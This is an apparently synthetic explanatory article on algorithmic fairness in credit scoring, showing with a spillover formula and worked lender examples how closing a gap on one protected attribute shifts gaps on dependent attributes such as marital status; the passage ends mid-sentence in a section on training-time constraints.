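# Fairness Interventions When Protected Attributes Are Statistically Dependent

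## Protected attributes, parity rules and why sex, education and marriage are dependent

Algorithmic fairness is the field of machine learning and statistics that studies how automated decisions differ between groups of people, such as men and women. A fairness intervention reduces a chosen difference by changing a system's data, training or decisions. Many interventions deal with one characteristic at a time, such as sex, age, education or marital status. In most populations these characteristics are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing one changes the probabilities of another. An intervention on one can therefore change outcomes across the others.

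Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. To equalize the rates, it approves 50 more women. Of the women, 300 are married and 200 are single; of the men, 200 are married and 300 are single. If the new approvals are split between married and single women in proportion to their numbers, 30 go to married women and 20 to single women. Since there are 500 married and 500 single applicants, the approval rate rises by six percentage points for married applicants and four for single applicants. The lender meant only to treat men and women alike, but it has also shifted the difference between married and single applicants by two points. This helps married applicants catch up if their approval rate was lower and puts them further ahead if it was already higher.

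### Classifiers and parity rules

The lender's system is a classifier, a rule that takes facts about a person, such as income and past payments, and assigns a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". Developers usually fit the rule to records of past clients whose outcomes they know. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or marital status, across which the system should be fair by law or convention. A gap is the difference in a stated rate between two groups, and a fairness constraint requires a particular gap to be zero or smaller than a set tolerance. The attribute named in the constraint is the targeted attribute, and any other protected attribute is untargeted. A spillover is a change that the intervention causes in the gap for an untargeted attribute.

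Fairness constraints differ in which rate they equalize across groups. Here, Ŷ = 1 means a favorable decision, Y = 1 means the person's true label is favorable (they would repay), and A is a protected attribute with two groups, 0 and 1.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of favorable decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equal opportunity requires the same equality among people whose true label is favorable: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).
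- Equalized odds requires it among people with the favorable true label and also among people with the unfavorable one: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Suppose that 400 of the lender's male applicants and 300 of its female applicants would repay. Before the intervention, its decisions might look like this:

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 10 points |
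| Approved, out of those who would repay | 280 of 400 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0 |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 |

This lender already satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, and it fails demographic parity only because fewer of the women would repay. Approving 50 more women gives demographic parity, but each of them would either repay or default, so the rates for men and women must become unequal in at least one of the two lower rows. Whether an intervention has worked on the targeted attribute, and whether it has done damage elsewhere, therefore depends on which row one uses to judge it.

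Published measures also vary. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sign of the demographic parity gap, so a negative value means the supposedly disadvantaged group is ahead. For equal opportunity, it compares the shares of good borrowers whom the model rejects, which gives a gap of the same size as comparing the shares approved. For equalized odds, it adds the gap among good borrowers to the gap among bad borrowers. The sum runs from 0 to 2, and a value of 0.2 can mean a single gap of 20 percentage points or two gaps of 10.

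### Dependence, phi and proxies

Two attributes A and B are independent when P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B) for every combination of their values, and dependent otherwise. In the lender's case 60% of the women and 40% of the men are married, so sex and marital status are dependent. For two attributes with two values each, the phi coefficient measures the strength of the dependence:

| | Married | Single |
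|---|---|---|
| Women | a = 300 | b = 200 |
| Men | c = 200 | d = 300 |

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here φ = (90,000 − 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.2. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is zero when they are independent and can reach 1 or −1 when one determines the other. Its sign depends only on which group comes first in the table. A statistics tutorial from Utrecht University defines φ² as the chi-squared statistic, the standard test of whether a table departs from independence, divided by the number of people. A large enough sample can therefore make a tiny φ highly statistically significant.

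Conditional dependence involves a third variable. A and B are conditionally independent given C when P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), which means that once C is known, A gives no further information about B. Suppose that 80% of the lender's older applicants and 20% of its younger ones are married, with no difference between the sexes within either age band. If two thirds of the women but only one third of the men are older, the overall marriage rates are again 60% for women and 40% for men. Age then explains all of the dependence between sex and marriage. The effect on the lender's approvals is the same, with 50 more approvals for women still going mostly to married people, because it depends on the overall dependence between sex and marriage, whatever the cause.

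Dependence between two protected attributes differs from the better-known problem of proxies, though the two are easy to confuse. A proxy is an ordinary feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy et al., 2021) gives the zip code as an example of a proxy for race, and warns that deleting every correlated feature may leave data of little use for prediction. A classifier that never receives an applicant's race can still reproduce a racial gap by inferring race from the address. Two protected attributes can affect each other's approval rates without any such inference. The lender above could hide marital status and everything correlated with it from its model, and approving more women would still change the approval rates of married and single people, because those women are married or single. The lender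 also can't dismiss marital status as irrelevant, since married and single people have their own claim to fair treatment. A protected attribute can also be a proxy for another, as marital status may well be for age.

### The Taiwanese credit card data

Researchers often test fairness methods on a public file of 30,000 credit card clients of a Taiwanese bank, which Yeh published as *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2009). The file gives each client's sex, education, marital status, age and credit limit, and their bills and payments over six months of 2005. The task is to predict whether the client will default the following month. About 22% of the clients defaulted. The file codes default as 1, so the favorable prediction for a lender is 0, and readers comparing published fairness gaps have to check which outcome each paper treats as positive.

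Le Quy and colleagues count 18,112 women (60.4%) and 11,888 men. There are 13,659 married clients (45.5%), 15,964 single clients and 377 others. The largest education group is the 14,030 clients with a university education. *Default of Credit Card Clients* has education and marriage codes that its documentation does not explain. *fairret* (2023), a paper on training classifiers under fairness penalties, drops 522 records that have these codes or belong to the "other" education group, which has 123 people and is too small to compare.

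Separate totals for each attribute cannot show whether the attributes are dependent. With 18,112 women and 13,659 married clients, about 8,246 women would be married if sex and marriage were independent. The same totals allow any number of married women from 1,771 to 13,659, so φ between sex and marriage could be from −0.89 to 0.74.

Le Quy and colleagues approached the joint pattern by learning a Bayesian network from the file. A Bayesian network is a diagram with one node per variable and arrows between some of them, and the variables with arrows into a node are its parents. The diagram stands for a way of factoring the joint distribution of all the variables:

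P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(X_d | parents of X_d)

The learning algorithm searches for the set of arrows that makes the observed data most probable, with a penalty for each arrow, so it adds an arrow only when the improvement in fit exceeds the penalty. To keep the search manageable, the survey first divided the numerical variables into bands. Age became 35 and under, 36 to 60, and over 60; credit limits, bills and payments each became low, medium or high. The survey also allowed no arrows out of the default label, because the aim was to see what leads to default.

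In the resulting network, default depends directly on the client's repayment status in July 2005 and on the credit limit, and only indirectly on the size of the bills. The paper reports that sex, education and marriage are conditionally dependent on each other.

That is good evidence that the three attributes are dependent in this population, but much weaker evidence of how strong the dependence is. The authors take a direct arrow as a sign of strong correlation, but in a sample of 30,000 even a weak association can be highly statistically significant. For example, *Default of Credit Card Clients Analytics and machine learning* (2022), a blog analysis of the file, counts 2,873 defaulters among the men (24.2%) and 3,763 among the women (20.8%). It reports a chi-squared of 47.91, a value that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred billion samples if sex and default were unrelated.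 Yet the corresponding φ, the square root of chi-squared divided by 30,000, is only 0.04 in magnitude. The link between sex and marriage could also be statistically clear but weak. The network also groups ages into bands, with 22-year-olds and 35-year-olds in the same one, so age may still explain some of the association between education and marriage that remains after the network accounts for age band.

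An arrow also has no sign, so a lender can't tell from it whether a spillover will help or harm. Le Quy and colleagues suggest that because protected attributes are often related, fairness on one may improve fairness on others. In Adult, a file of 1994 American census records that researchers use to predict income, they found an arrow from sex to race and inferred that a classifier made fair by sex would become fair by race. The arrow alone doesn't support that inference. In the opening example, the same dependence narrows or widens the marital gap depending on who was ahead at the start. The next section derives the general formula.

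Learned networks can also be unstable. In a second, larger American census file from 1994 and 1995, Le Quy and colleagues found no arrow between sex and race. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares graphs that two standard algorithms, PC and GES, learned from the Adult data. PC produced several directed paths from sex to salary. GES produced a direct path from sex to salary and no directed path from race. Both papers started from Adult, so conclusions about which of its attributes are connected depend partly on the choice of algorithm. A cross-tabulation with its φ involves no such choice and is more useful for predicting spillover.

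### Where the dependence comes from

Age is the most obvious common cause. Older people have had more time to marry, and where schooling has expanded quickly, they have also had less of it. *Credit Card Default Analysis*, a piece of student coursework on the Taiwanese file, found that the share of clients with university or graduate degrees falls with age, and attributed this to Taiwan having been a developing country when the older clients were young. Given these two trends, one would expect married clients to be less educated on average than single ones, even if schooling had no effect on whether people marry. It probably does have some effect, since people who study for longer tend to marry later, which would also make the married clients less educated on average.

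Selection into the customer base can create dependence between attributes that are independent in the general population. In a town split equally among married graduates, unmarried graduates, married non-graduates and unmarried non-graduates, marriage and education are independent. If a bank gives cards to everyone except the unmarried non-graduates, half of its graduate clients are married, and all of its non-graduate clients are. The bank's admission rule has produced a strong negative dependence between marriage and education among its clients (φ = −0.5).

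Nobody has documented the Taiwanese bank's rule, but its clients were clearly not a cross-section of the country. Six in ten were women and 35% had graduate degrees, according to NYC Data Science Academy's *Credit Card Defaults, Education and Age*, which notes that the source of the data does not specify whether the sample was random. As late as 2011, only about 46% of people aged 15 and over had a credit card, according to World Bank figures reproduced in *Taiwan*, a page of country statistics. The mix of clients also depends on the year, because a bank that issues cards freely has different clients from one that has just tightened its rules. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the file to a wave of defaults that followed the over-issuing of cards.

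For these reasons, a φ from one population is a poor guide to another. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) studies a lender with about 32,000 married borrowers, who make up 25% of its total, compared with 45.5% in the Taiwanese file. Repayment among that lender's married borrowers also differed by age, with 52% of the young ones having repaid, compared with 66% of the older ones.

The German credit data, another standard test set, differ more sharply. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes 1,000 loans, 310 of them to women. The women tended to be younger than the men and defaulted more often (35.2% against 27.7%), whereas in the Taiwan data men defaulted more often. The original German file also records sex and marital status in one combined field, with separate categories for married and divorced men but one category covering both married and divorced women, so an analyst cannot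 properly compute the φ between sex and marriage.

### Which of the three attributes the law protects

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of sex, marital status, race, color, religion, national origin, age (provided the applicant is able to enter a contract), income from public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act (Federal Register, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011). When Congress passed the Act in 1974, it covered only sex and marital status. Congress added the other grounds in 1976 (vLex, *Equal credit opportunity (Regulation B)*).

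Education is not on the Act's list of protected attributes, so an American lender that favors graduates does not break the Act by that fact alone. Whether education can justify a gap between protected groups is a harder question, discussed in a later section. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a creditor "shall not consider" sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). On its face, this rule is an obstacle to any intervention that closes a gap by applying different cutoff scores to men and women.

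None of this applied to a bank in Taiwan in 2005, so researchers who use its data have had to decide for themselves which attributes to treat as protected. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues list sex, education and marital status. *fairret* adds age to those three, while *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* records only gender and age as sensitive. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses the data to test predictions but does not analyze protected attributes, on the grounds that the demographic columns are coarse and specific to Taiwan and that its regulatory framing does not cover Taiwan. These choices determine which effects a study measures, so a study that leaves education off its list will not report a spillover onto education, however large.

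## The arithmetic of how closing one gap changes another

In the opening example, a lender closed a ten-point gap between men and women, which changed its marital gap by two points. Women were 60% of its married applicants and 40% of its single ones. The two-point change is the 20-point difference between those shares multiplied by the ten-point gap. This is exact only if the new approvals raise the approval rates of married and single women equally. Otherwise, the calculation needs a second term. The derivation below is this reference's own and uses invented cases, although several published results contain parts of it.

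### The spillover formula

Let A be the targeted attribute and B the untargeted one, each with values 0 and 1. Three quantities describe the starting point:

G_A = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

G_B = P(Ŷ = 1 | B = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B = 0)

d = P(A = 1 | B = 1) − P(A = 1 | B = 0)

The first two are the gaps. The third, d, is the difference in composition between B's two groups. It has the same sign as φ:

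d = φ × √[P(A = 1) P(A = 0) / (P(B = 1) P(B = 0))]

When both attributes split the population in half, d equals φ. When B splits it less evenly than A, d is larger in magnitude than φ. For the same φ, an intervention on sex therefore has a larger composition effect on a small minority than on a group that makes up half the population.

The two attributes, A and B, divide people into four cells, such as married men. Let c(a, b) be the change the intervention makes to the approval rate of the cell with A = a and B = b.

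1. The average change within group a of the targeted attribute is m(a) = P(B = 1 | A = a) c(a, 1) + P(B = 0 | A = a) c(a, 0). Exact demographic parity on A means that m(1) − m(0) = −G_A.
2. Each cell's change is this average plus a deviation: c(a, b) = m(a) + e(a, b). Within each group of A, the deviations average to zero.
3. The approval rate of group b of the untargeted attribute changes by P(A = 1 | B = b) c(1, b) + P(A = 0 | B = b) c(0, b). Subtracting the result for b = 0 from the result for b = 1 gives the change in G_B. The averages contribute d × m(1) − d × m(0), which is −d × G_A. The deviations contribute a remainder, S.

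Therefore:

change in G_B = −d × G_A + S

The first term, the composition effect, arises because B's groups contain different shares of A's groups. The remainder S, the selection effect, depends on whose decisions the intervention changes within each group of A. If the intervention closes only part of the gap, the change in G_A replaces −G_A.

A rearrangement makes S easier to read. Let g(a) = c(a, 1) − c(a, 0), which is how much more the B = 1 members of group a gained than the B = 0 members. Because the deviations average to zero, e(a, 1) = P(B = 0 | A = a) g(a) and e(a, 0) = −P(B = 1 | A = a) g(a). Substituting these gives

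S = w(1) g(1) + w(0) g(0), where w(a) = P(A = a) P(B = 1 | A = a) P(B = 0 | A = a) / [P(B = 1) P(B = 0)]

The two weights add up to 1 − φ². If the intervention treats married and single people alike within each sex, both g's are zero, and so is S. If it treats them differently, weak dependence does not shrink S, because the weights still add up to 0.99 at φ = 0.1.

To get the selection effect, take the covariance between B and the change in approval within each group of A, average it across the groups, and divide by the variance of B. A similar average appears in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), which studies how auditors estimate a racial gap in lending when they know only where applicants live. The paper proves that an estimate based on the racial mix of each neighborhood misses the true gap by a term that depends on the average covariance between race and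 approval within neighborhoods.

The name "composition effect" comes from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which labor economists use to split a wage difference between two groups. The composition effect is the part due to differences in characteristics such as schooling, and the rest is a "structure effect" (*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, 2017). The analyst must choose one group as the reference, and this choice can greatly change the result. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues compared deaths among male and female intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates. Differences in condition at admission raised men's mortality relative to women's by 2.1 percentage points when women were the reference, but lowered it by 0.7 points (not statistically significant) when men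 were.

The spillover formula needs no reference group, because m(a) averages over each group's own members, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on A reverses the signs of both d and G_A. It does rely on the convention that a change counts as even when everyone in a group of A gains or loses the same number of percentage points.

### Three cases with even changes

Each of the following cases has 1,000 applicants. A is sex (1 for men) and B is marital status (1 for married people). The lender closes the sex gap by raising every woman's chance of approval by the same number of percentage points, so there is no selection effect.

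| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 300, rate 0.50 | 200, rate 0.50 | 300, rate 0.38 |
| Single men | 200, rate 0.40 | 300, rate 0.40 | 200, rate 0.40 |
| Married women | 200, rate 0.40 | 300, rate 0.40 | 200, rate 0.28 |
| Single women | 300, rate 0.30 | 200, rate 0.30 | 300, rate 0.30 |
| d | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sex gap before | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.096 |
| Marriage gap before | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
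| Composition effect | −0.024 | +0.016 | −0.0192 |
| Marriage gap after | 0.096 | 0.096 | −0.0192 |

In case 1, the lender approves 46% of men and 34% of women, and 46% of married people and 34% of single people. Men are more common among the married applicants, so part of the married applicants' advantage comes from men's higher approval rate. Raising women's rates by 12 points closes the gender gap and also narrows the marriage gap from 12 points to 9.6, because the married rate rises to 50.8% and the single rate to 41.2%.

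Case 2 keeps the same four approval rates but swaps the numbers of married and single people within each sex. Most married applicants are now women, so women's lower approval rate offsets part of the advantage of being married. When the lender removes women's disadvantage, the marriage gap grows from 8 points to 9.6.

Case 3 has the same numbers of people as case 1, but being a man now adds ten points to the approval rate and being married subtracts two. Married and single applicants both start with a 34% approval rate, because the larger share of men among the married exactly offsets the two-point penalty. Closing the sex gap removes this offset and leaves married applicants 1.92 points behind single ones. A lender that checked both attributes beforehand would find only the sex gap, and would create a marital gap by closing it.

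Cases 1 and 2 end at the same gap, for a reason that also explains case 3. Applying the algebra above to the approval rates themselves, rather than to their changes, gives

G_B = d × G_A + w(1) h(1) + w(0) h(0)

where h(a) is the gap between B's groups within group a of A. Once the lender has reached parity on A, the first term is zero. Only the gaps within each sex remain, multiplied by weights that add up to 1 − φ². In cases 1 and 2 married people are ten points ahead within each sex and φ² is 0.04, so the final gap is 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.096. In case 3 it is −0.02 × 0.96 = −0.0192.

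The composition effect is the same whether the lender raises women's rates, cuts men's, or does some of each. In case 1, raising every woman's rate by 12 points adds 60 approvals, and cutting every man's by the same amount would remove 60, but the marriage gap ends at 9.6 points either way.

Real interventions often do some of each. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven methods on 12 tabular tasks with two protected attributes and found a zero-sum pattern, in which some groups gain while others lose. It contrasts this with earlier work on image and language models, where methods typically made the most privileged group worse off without helping the least privileged.

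### When the other gap shrinks, grows or reverses

If there is no selection effect and we label the groups so that A = 1 and B = 1 are ahead, the new gap on B is G_B − d × G_A.

- If d is negative, the gap grows, as in case 2.
- If d × G_A is positive but smaller than G_B, the gap shrinks, as in case 1.
- If d × G_A equals G_B, the gap closes completely.
- If d × G_A is larger than G_B, the gap reverses. It also ends up larger than it began if d × G_A is more than twice G_B.

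In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved a result that corresponds to complete closure. They considered a protected attribute recorded with errors, so that a share α of the people recorded in group 1 belong to group 0, and a share β of those recorded in group 0 belong to group 1. The gap between the recorded groups is then (1 − α − β) times the true gap. If B is the recorded attribute, 1 − α − β is d. The errors in their model are unrelated to the decisions, so the recorded groups differ only in composition, and closing the true gap closes the recorded one. This need not hold for sex and marital status, because married and single people of the same sex can have different approval rates.

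A reversal can happen only if the group that is ahead overall is behind within the groups of A. Chen, Kallus and colleagues give a toy example with this pattern, using two races and two neighborhoods. Of 100 people in the advantaged race, 70 live in the high-income neighborhood, compared with 30 of 100 in the other race. A lender approves 70% of the advantaged race and 80% of the other race in the high-income neighborhood. In the low-income neighborhood, it approves 20% and 30%. The advantaged race is therefore ten points ahead overall but ten points behind in each neighborhood. If the lender equalized the two neighborhoods with even changes, the formula gives a composition effect of −0.4 × 0.46 = −0.184, which would move the racial gap from 10 points to −8.4.

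The sign of d also appears to matter in experiments. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 methods to five datasets, targeting each of two attributes in turn, for a total of ten tasks. They coded the privileged group as 1 on both attributes. The methods worsened the untargeted gap less often when the correlation between the attributes was more positive, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across the tasks. They worsened it most often in the Taiwanese credit dataset, where the correlation between sex and age was −0.069.

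This agrees with the formula, but ten tasks built from five correlations are weak evidence. In two healthcare files with almost the same correlation, −0.015 and −0.016, the methods worsened the untargeted gap in 64% to 74% of tests on one but 49% to 52% on the other. None of the five correlations was larger than about 0.10 in absolute value. When groups are similar in size, correlations this weak let composition move the untargeted gap by at most a tenth of the change in the targeted gap, so a much larger spillover would have to come mainly from selection.

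### Selection effects without dependence

Suppose the lender has 250 applicants in each of the four cells, so sex and marriage are independent and d is zero. It approves 50% of men and 30% of women, whether married or single, so the marriage gap is zero. If it cut the approval rate to 30% for both married and single men, it would close the sex gap and leave the marriage gap at zero. Suppose it instead cuts only single men's rate, from 50% to 10%. Men's overall rate is again 30%, which closes the 20-point sex gap, but the lender now approves 40% of married people and 20% of single people, a marriage gap of 20 points.

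Molina and Loiseau (2022) note in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that even independent protected attributes can interact through a classifier, because its input features may carry information about several of them at once.

Selection effects can arise without anyone singling out a group. Reject option classification changes only the model's least certain decisions, giving favorable ones to the disadvantaged group and unfavorable ones to the advantaged group. Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain that when it targets sex but not race, it can reject more non-white men and accept more white women, because predictions tend to be uncertain for people with one advantaged and one disadvantaged characteristic. Both changes favor white people within their sex, so both g's are positive and the racial gap widens.

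A rule that seems neutral can still have a selection effect. In case 1, the lender could multiply all women's approval rates by the same factor, 0.46/0.34, instead of adding 12 points. Married women's approval rate would rise from 40% to about 54%, and single women's from 30% to about 41%. Because married women would gain more points, there would be a selection effect of +0.017, offsetting most of the composition effect of −0.024. The marriage gap would end at 0.113 rather than 0.096.

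Methods that look equivalent on standard measures can differ greatly in whose decisions they change. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained models with similar accuracy and fairness on five tabular datasets. Of the people whose decisions were changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had them changed by every method, on all five datasets. On a credit dataset the figure was below 2% for demographic parity, but this partly reflects how many decisions each method changed. One changed 0.42% on average and another 18.41%, so their overlap could hardly have exceeded 2%. On the Adult census data the averages ranged only from 8.57% to 18.89%, so the low overlap there is better evidence that the methods change different people's decisions. Randomness in training also affects whose decisions change. One method changed almost 19% of Adult decisions in an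 average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decisions changed in all ten runs.

Methods that affect different people can still have the same selection effect, since one married woman may take another's place. Comparing spillovers on the same data gives more direct evidence. The composition effect depends only on d and on how far the method closes the targeted gap, so any further difference between methods is due to selection. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports side effects of no more than 5% on the untargeted attribute for several methods, and much larger ones for two others, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Dang and colleagues that the harm depends on the method and, most importantly, on the correlation between attributes. Both factors matter in the formula, but correlation matters more only when the dependence is strong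 or the method spreads its changes evenly.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity compares only people whose true label is favorable. The derivation carries over with every probability restricted to those people, and d becomes

d⁺ = P(A = 1 | B = 1, Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | B = 0, Y = 1)

The composition effect on equal opportunity depends only on how the attributes are related among people who would repay. In case 1, sex and marriage are dependent among all applicants, but if 150 people in each cell would repay, the two attributes are independent among the repayers and the composition effect is zero. Conversely, suppose each cell has 250 applicants, and 200 married men, 100 single men, 100 married women and 200 single women would repay. Sex and marriage are then independent among all applicants, so φ calculated from all applicants is zero. But men are two thirds of the married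 repayers and one third of the single ones, so d⁺ is 1/3, and closing a 12-point equal opportunity gap between the sexes would change the marriage gap by four points.

Lamy and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their setting, where equal opportunity requires only the mixing rates among people with the favorable label. For equalized odds, the formula applies separately to each true label. The two spillovers can have opposite signs, so averaging the signed gaps may hide both.

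In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) added a constant to the model's score for each sex or each race in the Adult data and measured the effect on the other attribute. Their first criterion was accurate coverage, which requires the model to predict a high income for each group as often as the group really has one. Correcting by sex reduced the average error across races from 3.73 to 2.23 percentage points, and correcting by race reduced the error across sexes from 2.82 to 1.47. Under equal opportunity, correcting by one attribute barely changed the error for the other, which went from 8.66 to 8.53 across races and from 6.04 to 5.58 across sexes.

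These results give some support to Le Quy and colleagues' suggestion that fairness by sex would help fairness by race in Adult, at least under one criterion. But the improvement may not come from the dependence between sex and race. If a model predicts too few high incomes overall and has a coverage error in every group, correcting the total would help all races even if sex and race were independent.

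*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) covers a related case, in which a developer calculates an equalized odds correction from faulty records of a protected attribute, then applies it using the true attribute. The correction cannot increase the true gap for either label if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true label and true attribute, the errors in the records must be independent of the original prediction. Second, the error rates of the two groups must add up to no more than 1 for each label. The paper gives counterexamples for when either condition fails, and a moderate violation of the first is enough to increase the gap. Using marital status as a stand-in for sex would violate the first condition whenever married and single people of the same sex and true label have different approval rates.

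### Why parity on both attributes is always possible

The formula describes what happens when a lender constrains one attribute and ignores the other, but the lender can also constrain both. A rule that approves everyone, or no one, satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on any number of attributes, because its rates are the same in every group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use the same fact in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to show that their much larger set of constraints, which covers many subgroups, always has a solution.

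A lender can achieve demographic parity on both attributes without a constant rule. In case 1 the lender approves 400 of 1,000 people. It could instead approve the most creditworthy 40% of each cell: 120 married men, 80 single men, 80 married women and 120 single women. Total approvals stay the same, both gaps are zero, and the lender still uses its information about who is likely to repay. This requires different cutoffs by sex and marital status, which the law may forbid. Many other solutions exist, because parity on two attributes sets only two equations for four cell approval rates, but some of them leave gaps between cells. Closing the two gaps one at a time is less reliable, because closing the second can change the first.

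Spillover differs from the well-known impossibility theorems in algorithmic fairness. One of these involves calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay in each group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a simplified proof that when two groups have different rates of favorable labels, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. That conflict is between two definitions of fairness and arises with a single protected attribute. Parity on sex and parity on marriage apply one definition to two attributes, and a rule that gives everyone the same decision satisfies both.

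A solution may still be of little use. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that for some populations no rule satisfying equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant one. Their example has one protected attribute and one yes-or-no feature, which divide people into four cells:

| Protected group | Feature | Share of population | Chance of favorable label |
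|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 3/8 | 45% |
| 0 | Yes | 1/8 | 75% |
| 1 | No | 2/8 | 75% |
| 1 | Yes | 2/8 | 80% |

The most accurate rule rejects only the first cell and is right 68.75% of the time. It approves everyone in group 1 who deserves approval, but only about 36% of such people in group 0. Under equal opportunity, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone, which is right 65% of the time. Equal opportunity can reduce accuracy only when the available features leave the true label uncertain, since a perfect predictor satisfies it on every attribute. Adding a second protected attribute further restricts the allowed rules, so it can lower the best achievable accuracy but cannot raise it.

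## What each kind of fairness intervention does to attributes it does not target

Interventions that close the same gap between men and women in the same population differ in their spillover only through the selection effect, which depends on whose decisions each one changes. Each kind of intervention selects those people differently, usually without anyone checking their marital status. The lender examples below are again invented.

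### Changing the data before training

Reweighing takes labeled training records and gives each one a weight, which sets how much it counts when the model learns. A record from group a with label y gets the weight

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose a lender has these 1,000 past clients and reweighs them by sex:

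| | Repaid | Defaulted | Weight if repaid | Weight if defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married men | 170 | 30 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Single men | 230 | 70 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Married women | 180 | 120 | 1.167 | 0.75 |
| Single women | 120 | 80 | 1.167 | 0.75 |

Half the clients are men, 70% of all clients repaid, and 40% of all clients are men who repaid, so each man who repaid gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4 = 0.875. Weighting changes the repayment rate from 80% for men and 60% for women to 70% for both, so a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to favor men.

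Married and single clients both started at 70%. Balancing the labels by sex raised the married rate to 72.7% and lowered the single rate to 67.4%, mostly because women, whose rate went up, are 60% of the married clients. The same procedure can also reduce a gap. If 160 married men and 240 single men had repaid, married clients would have started four points behind single clients, and weighting would have brought both groups to exactly 70%. Reweighing by marriage afterward is not a reliable fix because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the second set of weights can undermine the first.

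The disparate impact remover changes the features instead. It comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). For each numerical feature, it finds a person's rank within their own group and substitutes the value at the same rank in a common distribution:

new value = F_M⁻¹(F_a(x))

F_a(x) is the share of group a with values up to x, and F_M⁻¹(u) is the median, across the groups, of their values at rank u. In the paper's example, which uses made-up SAT scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man two standard deviations above the male average goes from 500 to 625, and a woman at the same rank goes from 750 to 625. A partial repair moves each value only some of the way, which preserves more accuracy but leaves some of the gap.

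The repair keeps everyone's rank within their sex, so it also keeps any advantage married people have over single people of the same sex. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, married people average 20 points more than single people of the same sex, and a lender requires a score of 475. Before the repair, few married or single men pass, and the pass rate for married men is about five percentage points higher. Afterward, half of all men pass, and the gap is about 16 percentage points. Among women, the gap grows from six percentage points to eight. The gaps grow because the repair moves the middle of both sexes' distributions to the cutoff, where a small difference in scores changes many decisions.

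The ranking attribute need not be the protected one. The paper's example is the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. Because the school a student attended correlates with race, equalizing across schools also affects the balance by race, so spillover can be used deliberately.

SMOTE, the standard oversampling method, creates synthetic examples of the rarer label from existing examples and their nearest neighbors. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) found that on the Adult census income data, SMOTE raised the demographic parity gap between the sexes or races from 0.21 to 0.33, because it balanced the labels and ignored the protected attribute. The paper's alternative, Fair-SMOTE, divides the records into four groups by label and protected attribute, then adds synthetic records until all four are as large as the largest. It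 builds each synthetic record from a real one and two close neighbors in the same group. It then deletes records for which a simple model's prediction changes when the protected attribute is flipped. In the Taiwanese credit data, flipping sex changed the prediction for 6% of records.

Fair-SMOTE can greatly magnify the characteristics of a small group. High-income women are about 3% of Adult, and Fair-SMOTE makes them a quarter of the balanced data by adding roughly a dozen synthetic women for every real one. The racial mix of those few real women then has far more influence on the data. Chen and colleagues blame this kind of side effect for the method's harm to untargeted attributes. In the lender's table above, Fair-SMOTE would raise each of the four groups to 400 clients. If the synthetic clients were married as often as the real ones in their group, the repayment rates for married and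 single clients, which started equal, would become 53.2% and 47.0%.

### Constraining the model during training

Logistic regression and similar classifiers give each person a score. The decision boundary is where the score changes from a rejection to an approval. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, limited the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's signed distance from the boundary, which is positive for people the model approves:

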